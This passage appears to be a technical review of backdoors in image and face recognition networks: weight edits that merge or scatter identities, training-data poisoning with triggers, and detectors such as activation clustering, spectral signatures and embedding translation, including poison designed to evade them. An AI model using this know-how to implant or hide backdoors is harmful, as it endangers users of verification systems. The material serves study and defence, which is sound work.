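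The table shows accuracy on the removed class and on all the others. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the removed direction was the embedding of the class's name.

| Network and images | Removed class, before | Removed class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.03% | 0% | 94.47% | 94.97% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 92.00% | 0% | 77.69% | 77.65% |
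| Vision transformer, tissue samples | 96.83% | 0% | 87.49% | 87.14% |
| CLIP, ImageNet (bison) | 100% | 6% | 67.33% | 67.76% |
| CLIP, ImageNet (fire salamander) | 94% | 22% | 67.36% | 67.25% |

Zero accuracy on the removed classes is less impressive than it looks. Ignoring any constants, the edit makes the removed class score zero on every image. The weight vectors of a simplex add up to zero, so the other classes' scores also add up to zero, and at least one of them must be zero or higher. The removed class therefore almost never has the highest score, however its images are arranged. CLIP's class directions need not form a simplex, which may be why some images of its removed classes were still classified correctly.

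Accuracy on the other classes, which is more informative, barely changed in a convolutional network, a vision transformer and CLIP, so the edit's selectivity isn't specific to FaceNet. However, Le and colleagues didn't test for scattering in the verification sense, which means that two images of a removed class no longer match each other.

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) avoids disturbing the other classes differently. The method first subtracts from the target's centroid everything that a combination of the other classes' centroids can reproduce, then removes only the direction that remains. Because this direction is perpendicular to all the other centroids, the edit doesn't move them. The method needs images of every class, whereas weight surgery needs only images of the target. It also edits a series of layers,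 with larger changes in the deeper ones.

### Embeddings that fill fewer dimensions

The prediction that scattered pairs will be near 90 degrees depends on photographs differing from their centroid in many directions. If they vary along 511 directions, the spread around 90 degrees is about 2.5 degrees, but it grows to 8 degrees with 50 directions and 13 with 20. With that few directions, some scattered pairs would still be close enough to match.

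Real face networks seem to be nearer the lower end. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of several leading systems lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. The embeddings vary a lot along some directions and very little along the rest, which they call a variance dichotomy. They show that this makes both scattering and merging less effective, though they call it only a weak defence.

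Khan and colleagues found signs of the same thing in FaceNet. Scattering widened the angle by very different amounts from pair to pair, whereas independent departures in 511 dimensions would put nearly every pair within five degrees of perpendicular. When they scattered 57 people in one model, the scattered pairs became more alike again and the attack weakened. A shortage of spare dimensions could cause this, though they didn't test that.

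In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) wanted to make general-purpose image networks unusable for face recognition. They computed the centroids of 320 people and removed the 192 directions along which those centroids differed most (256 for one network), which make up a large part of the space in which people differ. They then tested the result on other people, with a threshold meant to accept one in 10,000 pairs of strangers.

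On VGGFace2 photographs, a matcher trained on CLIP's embeddings accepted 14.1 per cent of same-person pairs before the edit and 2.3 per cent after it. On CelebA, another celebrity collection, the share fell only from 19.8 to 13.0 per cent. So the directions that distinguish 320 people also help to distinguish people outside that group, which wouldn't happen if every person's centroid pointed in an unrelated direction. The edited CLIP kept 98.3 per cent of its original nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet. George and colleagues did not edit any face recognition networks, where identity is much easier to read from the embeddings. One such network, ArcFace, accepted 79.6 per cent of same-person pairs in the same VGGFace2 test.

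An edit also affects other people more when the embeddings have fewer effective dimensions. If all embeddings lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, removing one direction would raise 1 − cos θ for a random pair by one part in 49 instead of one in 511. One edit would still do little harm, but 40 edits would remove most of the dimensions.

### Detecting an edited model

The simplest way to check for edits is to compare the model file's fingerprint with the original's. Dumford and Scheirer suggest this, but Khan and colleagues point out that it fails when a third party has fine-tuned the model, because any fine-tuning changes the file and there is no trusted fingerprint for the new version. A mismatch also doesn't reveal whom an edit targets.

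Checking the rank of the last layer's weight matrix can reveal weight surgery directly, without any photographs. The rank is the number of independent directions that the layer's output can span. Training is noisy enough that a layer with 512 outputs normally has rank 512. After one direction is deleted, no input can produce output along it, so the rank drops to 511. Zehavi and colleagues confirmed that one singular value (a measure of how strongly the matrix acts along a direction) becomes zero while the others hardly change.

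Khan and colleagues instead look for disagreement between two layers. Removing a direction at the output leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they can still separate the target's photographs from other people's. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that removing a class direction from a classifier's features suppresses the class at the output while the network still encodes it internally.

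FaceNet's last nonlinear layer, shortly before the edited one, separates same-person from different-person pairs with 99 per cent accuracy. For this layer and for the final layer, Khan and colleagues measured the cosine distances of 64 same-person and 64 different-person pairs and fitted a bell curve to each group. They could do this on the edited model itself, so the check needs no clean copy. For any new pair, each layer then gives a score between 0 and 1:

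score = p(different) / [p(same) + p(different)]

p(same) and p(different) are the heights of the two curves at the pair's distance. If the earlier layer gives a score of 0.97 and the final layer gives 0.02, the scores differ by 0.95, which suggests that an edit has merged two people. The reverse pattern suggests scattering. The check flags any pair whose scores differ by more than a set limit, which Khan and colleagues chose using only ordinary pairs.

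They tested 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four scattered people each. With the limit set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 ordinary pairs, the check caught 95.6 per cent of merged pairs and 92.0 per cent of scattered people. That error rate could still be a burden, since a border system making 100,000 ordinary comparisons a day would raise about 100 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the check caught 92.5 per cent of merged pairs. At the strictest setting, where the false-alarm rate for merging was about one in 60,000, it caught 88.9 per cent of merged pairs and 82.1 per cent of scattered people.

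Scattered pairs are harder to catch because some widen only a little, so the final layer's score doesn't change enough. Merged lookalikes are also difficult because even the earlier layer may not clearly distinguish them. The results cover only FaceNet, with few edits per model, and Khan and colleagues report that detection gets worse as the number of edits grows.

Zehavi et al. and Bowditch et al. both show that attackers can adapt weight surgery to get around some obstacles, so a model that passes one of these checks may still contain an edit.

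## Poisoning experiments: what hidden triggers do to the clusters

Weight surgery requires editing a finished network, but an attacker who can't do that may still be able to tamper with the training data. The attacker usually pastes a small trigger onto some images, labels them as a target class and lets the victim train the network as normal. The network learns to classify ordinary images correctly but to assign any image with the trigger to the target class.

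The softmax loss is computed the same way whether a label is true or false. Training therefore moves the features of a triggered plane photograph labelled "bird" toward the bird weight vector, while it moves those of ordinary plane photographs toward the plane weight vector. Only the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of photograph, so the earlier layers have to learn to detect it.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) plots the effect of poisoning on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1 per cent. At the pixel level, triggered images look like clean images of their own class. In the embeddings, triggered images from all nine other classes land in one compact region near the target class and are less spread out than the clean classes. The plot is a two-dimensional projection, so the spread in other directions could differ.

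*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the poison rate across the whole training set from the rate within one class. Adding 500 triggered images to the target class in CIFAR-10 poisons about 1 per cent of the training set but 9 per cent of the class. The rate within the class matters more for the shape of the cluster.

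### Why triggered images form their own group

After poisoning, the target label covers both clean and triggered images. Their features don't have to cluster together for the loss to be low, and they often don't, because the network can use the trigger as a shortcut and ignore the rest of the image.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, poisoned the training data of a network on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset. They added a trigger to 200 images from a single class and gave them the target label. Although these images made up only 0.5 per cent of the training data, the network classified 54.6 per cent of triggered images from all classes as the target. This rose to 67.1 per cent with 2,000 images from that one class, and to 95.8 per cent with 2,000 from ten classes. When the trigger was pasted onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the network classified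 them as the target at least 98.7 per cent of the time. In a plot of the embeddings, triggered images from two classes partly overlapped but stayed apart from the target's ordinary images.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives a similar shortcut in a simplified model that can learn which input direction to respond to. Training on poisoned data creates a trigger detector in the model. For small amounts of poison, the detector's contribution to a triggered input's score grows with the fourth power of the trigger's strength, so doubling the strength multiplies the contribution by 16. If the features are instead random and fixed, the detector vanishes in high dimensions.

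### A wide class made of two narrow groups

Triggered images can be tightly clustered while the class they join gets wider. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give the covariance of such a mixture. Adding up the variance over all directions gives

V = (1 − ε) V_clean + ε V_trig + ε(1 − ε) |Δ|²

where ε is the share of the class that carries the trigger, V_clean and V_trig are the variances of the two groups around their own means, and |Δ| is the distance between those means. The last term doesn't depend on how tight either group is.

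Suppose embeddings have length one, every image is 15 degrees from the centre of its own group, and the two centres are 60 degrees apart.

| Share of the class with the trigger | Variance of the class |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.067 |
| 1% | 0.076 |
| 5% | 0.111 |
| 10% | 0.151 |
| 50% | 0.300 |

At 10 per cent, the class has more than twice its clean variance. Even if the triggered images all shrank to a single point, the variance would be 0.147. But most collapse measures average over classes, and with ten classes the average would only rise from 0.067 to 0.075, so these measures can easily fail to reveal a poisoned class.

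### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed looking for the second group directly. The method needs the training data but no trusted clean set.

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training input through it and keep the output of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate these vectors by class and reduce each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
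4. Split each class in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits a clean class too. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without a cluster, then use the new network to classify that cluster. It mostly gives clean images the label they already had and assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from. Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15 per cent poison split 85 to 15. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was less dependable. One class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

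On MNIST with 10 per cent poison, the method sorted 99.97 per cent of images correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on American traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was an invented signature at the end of the text. Accuracy was still 99.9 per cent when Chen and colleagues tested a more varied class, made by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9, and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s.

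They suggest that this works because the network still has to distinguish clean 4s from the merged class, which keeps poisoned 4s close to clean ones. It never has to distinguish 7s from 8s once they share a label. This differs slightly from the result on German traffic signs, where the trigger mattered more than the source class. How much information about the source class remains in the embedding probably depends on the trigger and the network.

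### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for the same two groups without clustering. If a class contains two separated groups, its embeddings vary unusually widely along the line between the group means. For each class, the method subtracts the mean embedding, finds the direction of greatest variance (the top singular vector), and scores each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the model from scratch.

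The paper proves that the poison stands out along this direction if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any single direction. With 10 per cent of the class poisoned, the means must be 7.7σ apart, and with 1 per cent, 24.5σ. This is a sufficient condition, so the method can also succeed with less separation.

High-dimensional cones can meet this requirement more easily than you would expect from those numbers, because their variance is spread over many directions. In the 15-degree example, the means are about 84σ apart if the images vary evenly over 511 directions. If they vary over only 20, the means are 17σ apart, which is enough for 10 per cent poison but not for 1 per cent.

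The experiments used a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884. In the main set of attacks, with 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left at most seven of them. In the worst case with 250 poisoned images, 57 remained, but retraining cut attack success from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent. Because the defence removes the same number of images from every class, it discards many clean ones, but ordinary accuracy stayed between 92 and 93 per cent.

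### When the groups mix

Separation is not a general property of backdoors, though these early results made it look like one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and separation is one such assumption. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) studies poison designed to suppress separation.

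Tang and colleagues broke the assumption with a trigger that works only on chosen source classes. Besides the falsely labelled images, they added some triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer predicted the target, so the network had to combine it with features of the source class. With 2.1 per cent of the training data contaminated, the network classified 97 per cent of triggered source images as the target, against 12.1 per cent of triggered images from other classes. The embeddings of triggered and clean images mixed, and activation clustering failed.

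Their own defence compares each class with the others. It treats each embedding as a class identity plus a variation, such as pose or lighting, and assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. Given that shared variation, it tests whether two centres fit a class's embeddings much better than one. The assumption is plausible for faces and traffic signs but less so for a class like "pets".

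Detection has also worked poorly against attacks that don't change the labels or the training data in this way. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures flagged 135 of 800 images in a class known to contain 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers found in ordinary networks, and the silhouette scores of clean and mixed sets overlapped heavily. Nobody had trained those networks on two populations under one label, so there was less reason to expect two clusters.

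How clearly the groups separate also depends on the layer. *FLARE* (2024) found that for one attack, the groups were separate in shallow and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. For another attack, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, most layers showed no clear separation.

Checking a finished network for backdoors without its training data has related problems. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that a small amount of poisoned training data may leave a signal too weak to detect, and that a clean class with unusually strong features can set off a false alarm.

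Neural collapse is a more basic reason to expect clean and triggered images to mix. Granziol argues that training pushes every image with the target label towards the same class mean, whether or not the label is correct. If the class collapsed completely, clean and triggered training images would have the same final embedding, so neither clustering nor spectral signatures could separate them. These defences can therefore work only if the collapse is incomplete or they use an earlier layer.

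### Does poison disrupt neural collapse?

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) propose that backdoors and neural collapse work against each other, because collapse is symmetric between classes, whereas a trigger makes the network assign any input containing it to one class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean and poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB and compared the usual measures of collapse.

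The poison rate in these experiments is the share of every other class that the attacker adds the trigger to and moves into the target class. Even at a low rate, triggered images can therefore make up most of the target class. At 5 per cent on CIFAR-100, the attacker moves 25 images from each of the other 99 classes, so about 2,475 triggered images join 500 clean ones. At 20 per cent on GTSRB, triggered images make up at least three quarters of the target class.

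All the measures in the table are zero at full collapse.

| Measure | CIFAR-100, clean | 1% | 5% | GTSRB, clean | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.348 | 2.254 | 5.062 |
| Unequal lengths, class means | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.178 |
| Unequal lengths, weight vectors | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
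| Weights not aligned with means | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.238 |
| Nearest-mean rule disagrees | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.168 |

On GTSRB, the spread within classes rises more than thirtyfold. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues saw no significant difference in spread or in the nearest-mean rule, and on CIFAR-100 the spread falls slightly at 5 per cent. So the results don't support their statement that clean networks collapse at least as far on every measure. The results better support a narrower finding, that poison makes the weight vectors less equal in length and aligns them less closely with the class means. On CIFAR-10, the target class consistently had the shortest vectors.

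The mixture formula may explain part of the CIFAR-100 pattern. The term ε(1 − ε) is largest when half the class carries the trigger, which is almost exactly the case at a 1 per cent poison rate. At 5 per cent, triggered images make up 83 per cent of the class, so the term is smaller. But the target is only one class in 100, so differences this small could also be due to chance.

At 20 per cent poison, many GTSRB classes must have been disturbed, not only the target class. The nearest-mean measure averages over all 43 classes, so the target class could contribute at most 0.023 to the measured value of 0.168.

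One possible explanation for the disruption is class imbalance, which can distort the geometry without any backdoor. Poisoning moves images into the target class, making it much larger than the others. On CIFAR-100 at a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the target class has 2,975 images and every other class has 475. Comparison with a clean network trained on the same class sizes would show how much of the disruption comes from the trigger, but the clean networks in the paper were trained on the original sizes.

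### Resetting the last layer

Gu and colleagues also use the idea to repair poisoned networks. They replace the last layer's weights with a randomly oriented simplex ETF, freeze them, and fine-tune the rest of the network on a small set of clean images. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

They tested the repair against two attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with a 10 per cent poison rate. BadNets uses a fixed patch as its trigger, while TrojanNN designs its trigger to excite particular neurons in a trained network. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

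| Network and attack | Before | Plain fine-tuning, 5% of data | Simplex repair, 5% of data | Simplex repair, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 88.95%, 95.06% | 91.63%, 10.03% | 91.77%, 2.85% | 90.24%, 4.22% |
| ResNet-18, TrojanNN | 91.17%, 99.90% | 91.92%, 3.12% | 92.39%, 0.04% | 91.01%, 0.00% |
| Vision transformer, BadNets | 95.43%, 87.06% | 96.06%, 20.46% | 91.99%, 1.15% | 87.55%, 1.60% |
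| Vision transformer, TrojanNN | 96.67%, 100% | 95.94%, 100% | 95.34%, 10.76% | 95.04%, 10.11% |

The repair works well on the ResNet, but on the transformer it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points against BadNets with 5 per cent of the data, and by 7.9 points with 1 per cent. The transformer figures come from single runs. With 5 per cent of the data, an older method called Neural Cleanse did better on the transformer against both attacks, cutting their success rates to 0.28 and 2.33 per cent with no loss of accuracy. With 1 per cent, however, TrojanNN's success rate after Neural Cleanse was 40.96 per cent.

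Photo-filter triggers were harder to remove than patch triggers. When the trigger was a filter that blurs and greys the whole picture, the repair cut the ResNet's accuracy from 93.66 to 85.4 per cent and left attack success at 14.9 per cent on average, with large differences between runs.

The most revealing experiment was designed to test an attacker who knows about the defence. Gu and colleagues trained a poisoned network with its last layer fixed as a simplex from the start. If backdoors and collapse were incompatible, this should have stopped the attack or badly weakened it. The attack still succeeded 90.65 per cent of the time, compared with 95.06 per cent for the ordinary poisoned network. They treat the drop as support for incompatibility, but it left the backdoor largely effective.

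Theory gives little reason to expect otherwise. Yang and colleagues' result treats the embeddings as free variables and fixes the classifier weights as a simplex. Under these conditions, every training input's embedding lies along the weight vector of its label, even if the label is false, so full collapse and a perfect backdoor can coexist. Fixing the last layer also doesn't limit what the earlier layers can learn about the trigger.

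The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that the repair works by restoring symmetry. The network's last layer was a fixed simplex, so it was already perfectly symmetric, yet replacing it with a new random simplex and fine-tuning cut attack success to 2.56 per cent. More likely, the new random weight vectors break the link between embeddings and classes, and the network has to rebuild it from clean data alone. A random last layer without the simplex structure would be a useful comparison. The repair also doesn't seem to need strong collapse, since it cut attack success from 94.78 to 0.86 per cent on a network whose training had stopped as soon as it reached zero error.

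Poisoning has even coincided with tighter clusters. In language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, found that within-class variance fell from 647,367 to 56, from 41,782 to 2.3 and from 43,052 to 3.1.

### Poisoned face recognition networks

Face verification has no target class at test time, so a backdoor needs a different goal. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and afterwards anyone else who wears it matches the insider. This works only if triggered faces of different people form their own cone.

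Earlier work had produced such a backdoor by changing both the training loss and the data, but Le Roux and colleagues showed that poisoned data is enough. They fine-tuned five network designs, already trained with SphereFace, CosFace or ArcFace losses, on data in which 5 per cent of the faces carried a trigger and were labelled as the same person. The networks then matched pairs of different people wearing the trigger in close to 100 per cent of cases, while accuracy on ordinary faces barely changed. Large margins did not prevent the attack, probably because they tighten the triggered cone as they do the others.

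A poison rate of 0.05 per cent was enough for one network trained with the CosFace loss to learn the backdoor, with at least 99.5 per cent success on seven test sets. At 0.01 per cent, success was between 0.4 and 4.2 per cent. With 1,024 faces in a batch, only about one batch in ten contains a triggered face at that lower rate, and the researchers suggest that the network forgets the trigger in between.

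A "master face" backdoor, in which one triggered face matches many ordinary people, never had a success rate above 15.2 per cent. Such an attack is difficult because the cones are nearly perpendicular to each other. The squared cosines between a unit vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so a single embedding can be within 60 degrees of no more than four perpendicular centres.

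A backdoor attack on a complete system has to overcome other obstacles. In one pipeline with a face detector and a check for printed photographs, the attack with a small patch succeeded only 19.8 per cent of the time, mainly because the check rejected most triggered faces. With a wave pattern across the whole face, the attack succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time. With a real sticky note as the trigger, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time for photographs taken on the same day, but about 20 per cent across different days.

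Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and limiting the number of photographs per person, so that no single identity can contain enough poisoned photographs to implant a backdoor. They also tested a defence called Early Identity Pruning. Networks trained from scratch learn a poisoned identity unusually fast, because a trigger is easier to recognise than a face. The defence tracks accuracy for each identity and removes the best-recognised one every 500 batches until it has removed ten. The backdoor was gone by batch 3,000 in all five designs, and removing nine innocent identities did no visible harm.

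Another of their results suggests a way around both measures. For the master-face attack, they gave triggered faces randomly shuffled labels. The attack failed, but in tests of the network alone, triggered faces matched one another in 95.5 to 100 per cent of cases. With random labels, the trigger doesn't help predict the correct identity, so the loss probably favours placing all triggered faces at one shared position that isn't tied to any identity. No identity would then exceed its limit or stand out as easy to learn. In the full pipeline described above, the match rate was lower, ranging from 2.4 to 61.4 per cent depending on the trigger.

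### Comparing the embeddings of two networks

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) checks each photograph with two face networks. Separately trained networks arrange faces similarly enough that a single linear layer can translate one network's embeddings into the other's space. Training this layer takes only about 13,000 unlabelled faces. If a photograph activates a backdoor in one network, that network's embedding shifts to match the wrong person while the other network's doesn't change, so the cosine similarity between the two embeddings drops after translation.

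The researchers trained FaceNet with the ArcFace loss on CASIA-WebFace and poisoned it so that one chosen impostor would pass as one chosen victim when wearing a trigger. A large checkerboard worked 98.74 per cent of the time on average, and they kept 23 of the networks trained with it. A tiny square averaged only 39.35 per cent and varied hugely across networks, so they kept just the six that had learned it well.

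In a plot of one successful attack, the features of the impostor's triggered photographs moved towards the victim's cluster. The features of the impostor's clean photographs also shifted somewhat, so the backdoor had disturbed the impostor's cone.

The table shows results for backdoored FaceNets paired with a clean network called InsightFace. The ranges cover both triggers and both directions of translation.

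| Clean photographs wrongly flagged | Triggered photographs missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76–91% |
| 1% | 32–49% |
| 5% | 2–13% |

The false alarm rate in the last row would hardly be acceptable in a border system, and in the first row the check misses most attacks. Unnervik and colleagues expect it to do better against stronger backdoors, which move the embedding further from where the clean network puts it. The check also worked when both networks had backdoors, as long as the backdoors were different, but it doesn't identify which network is at fault. Le Roux and colleagues think it should also catch triggers that work for anyone, but they didn't test it.
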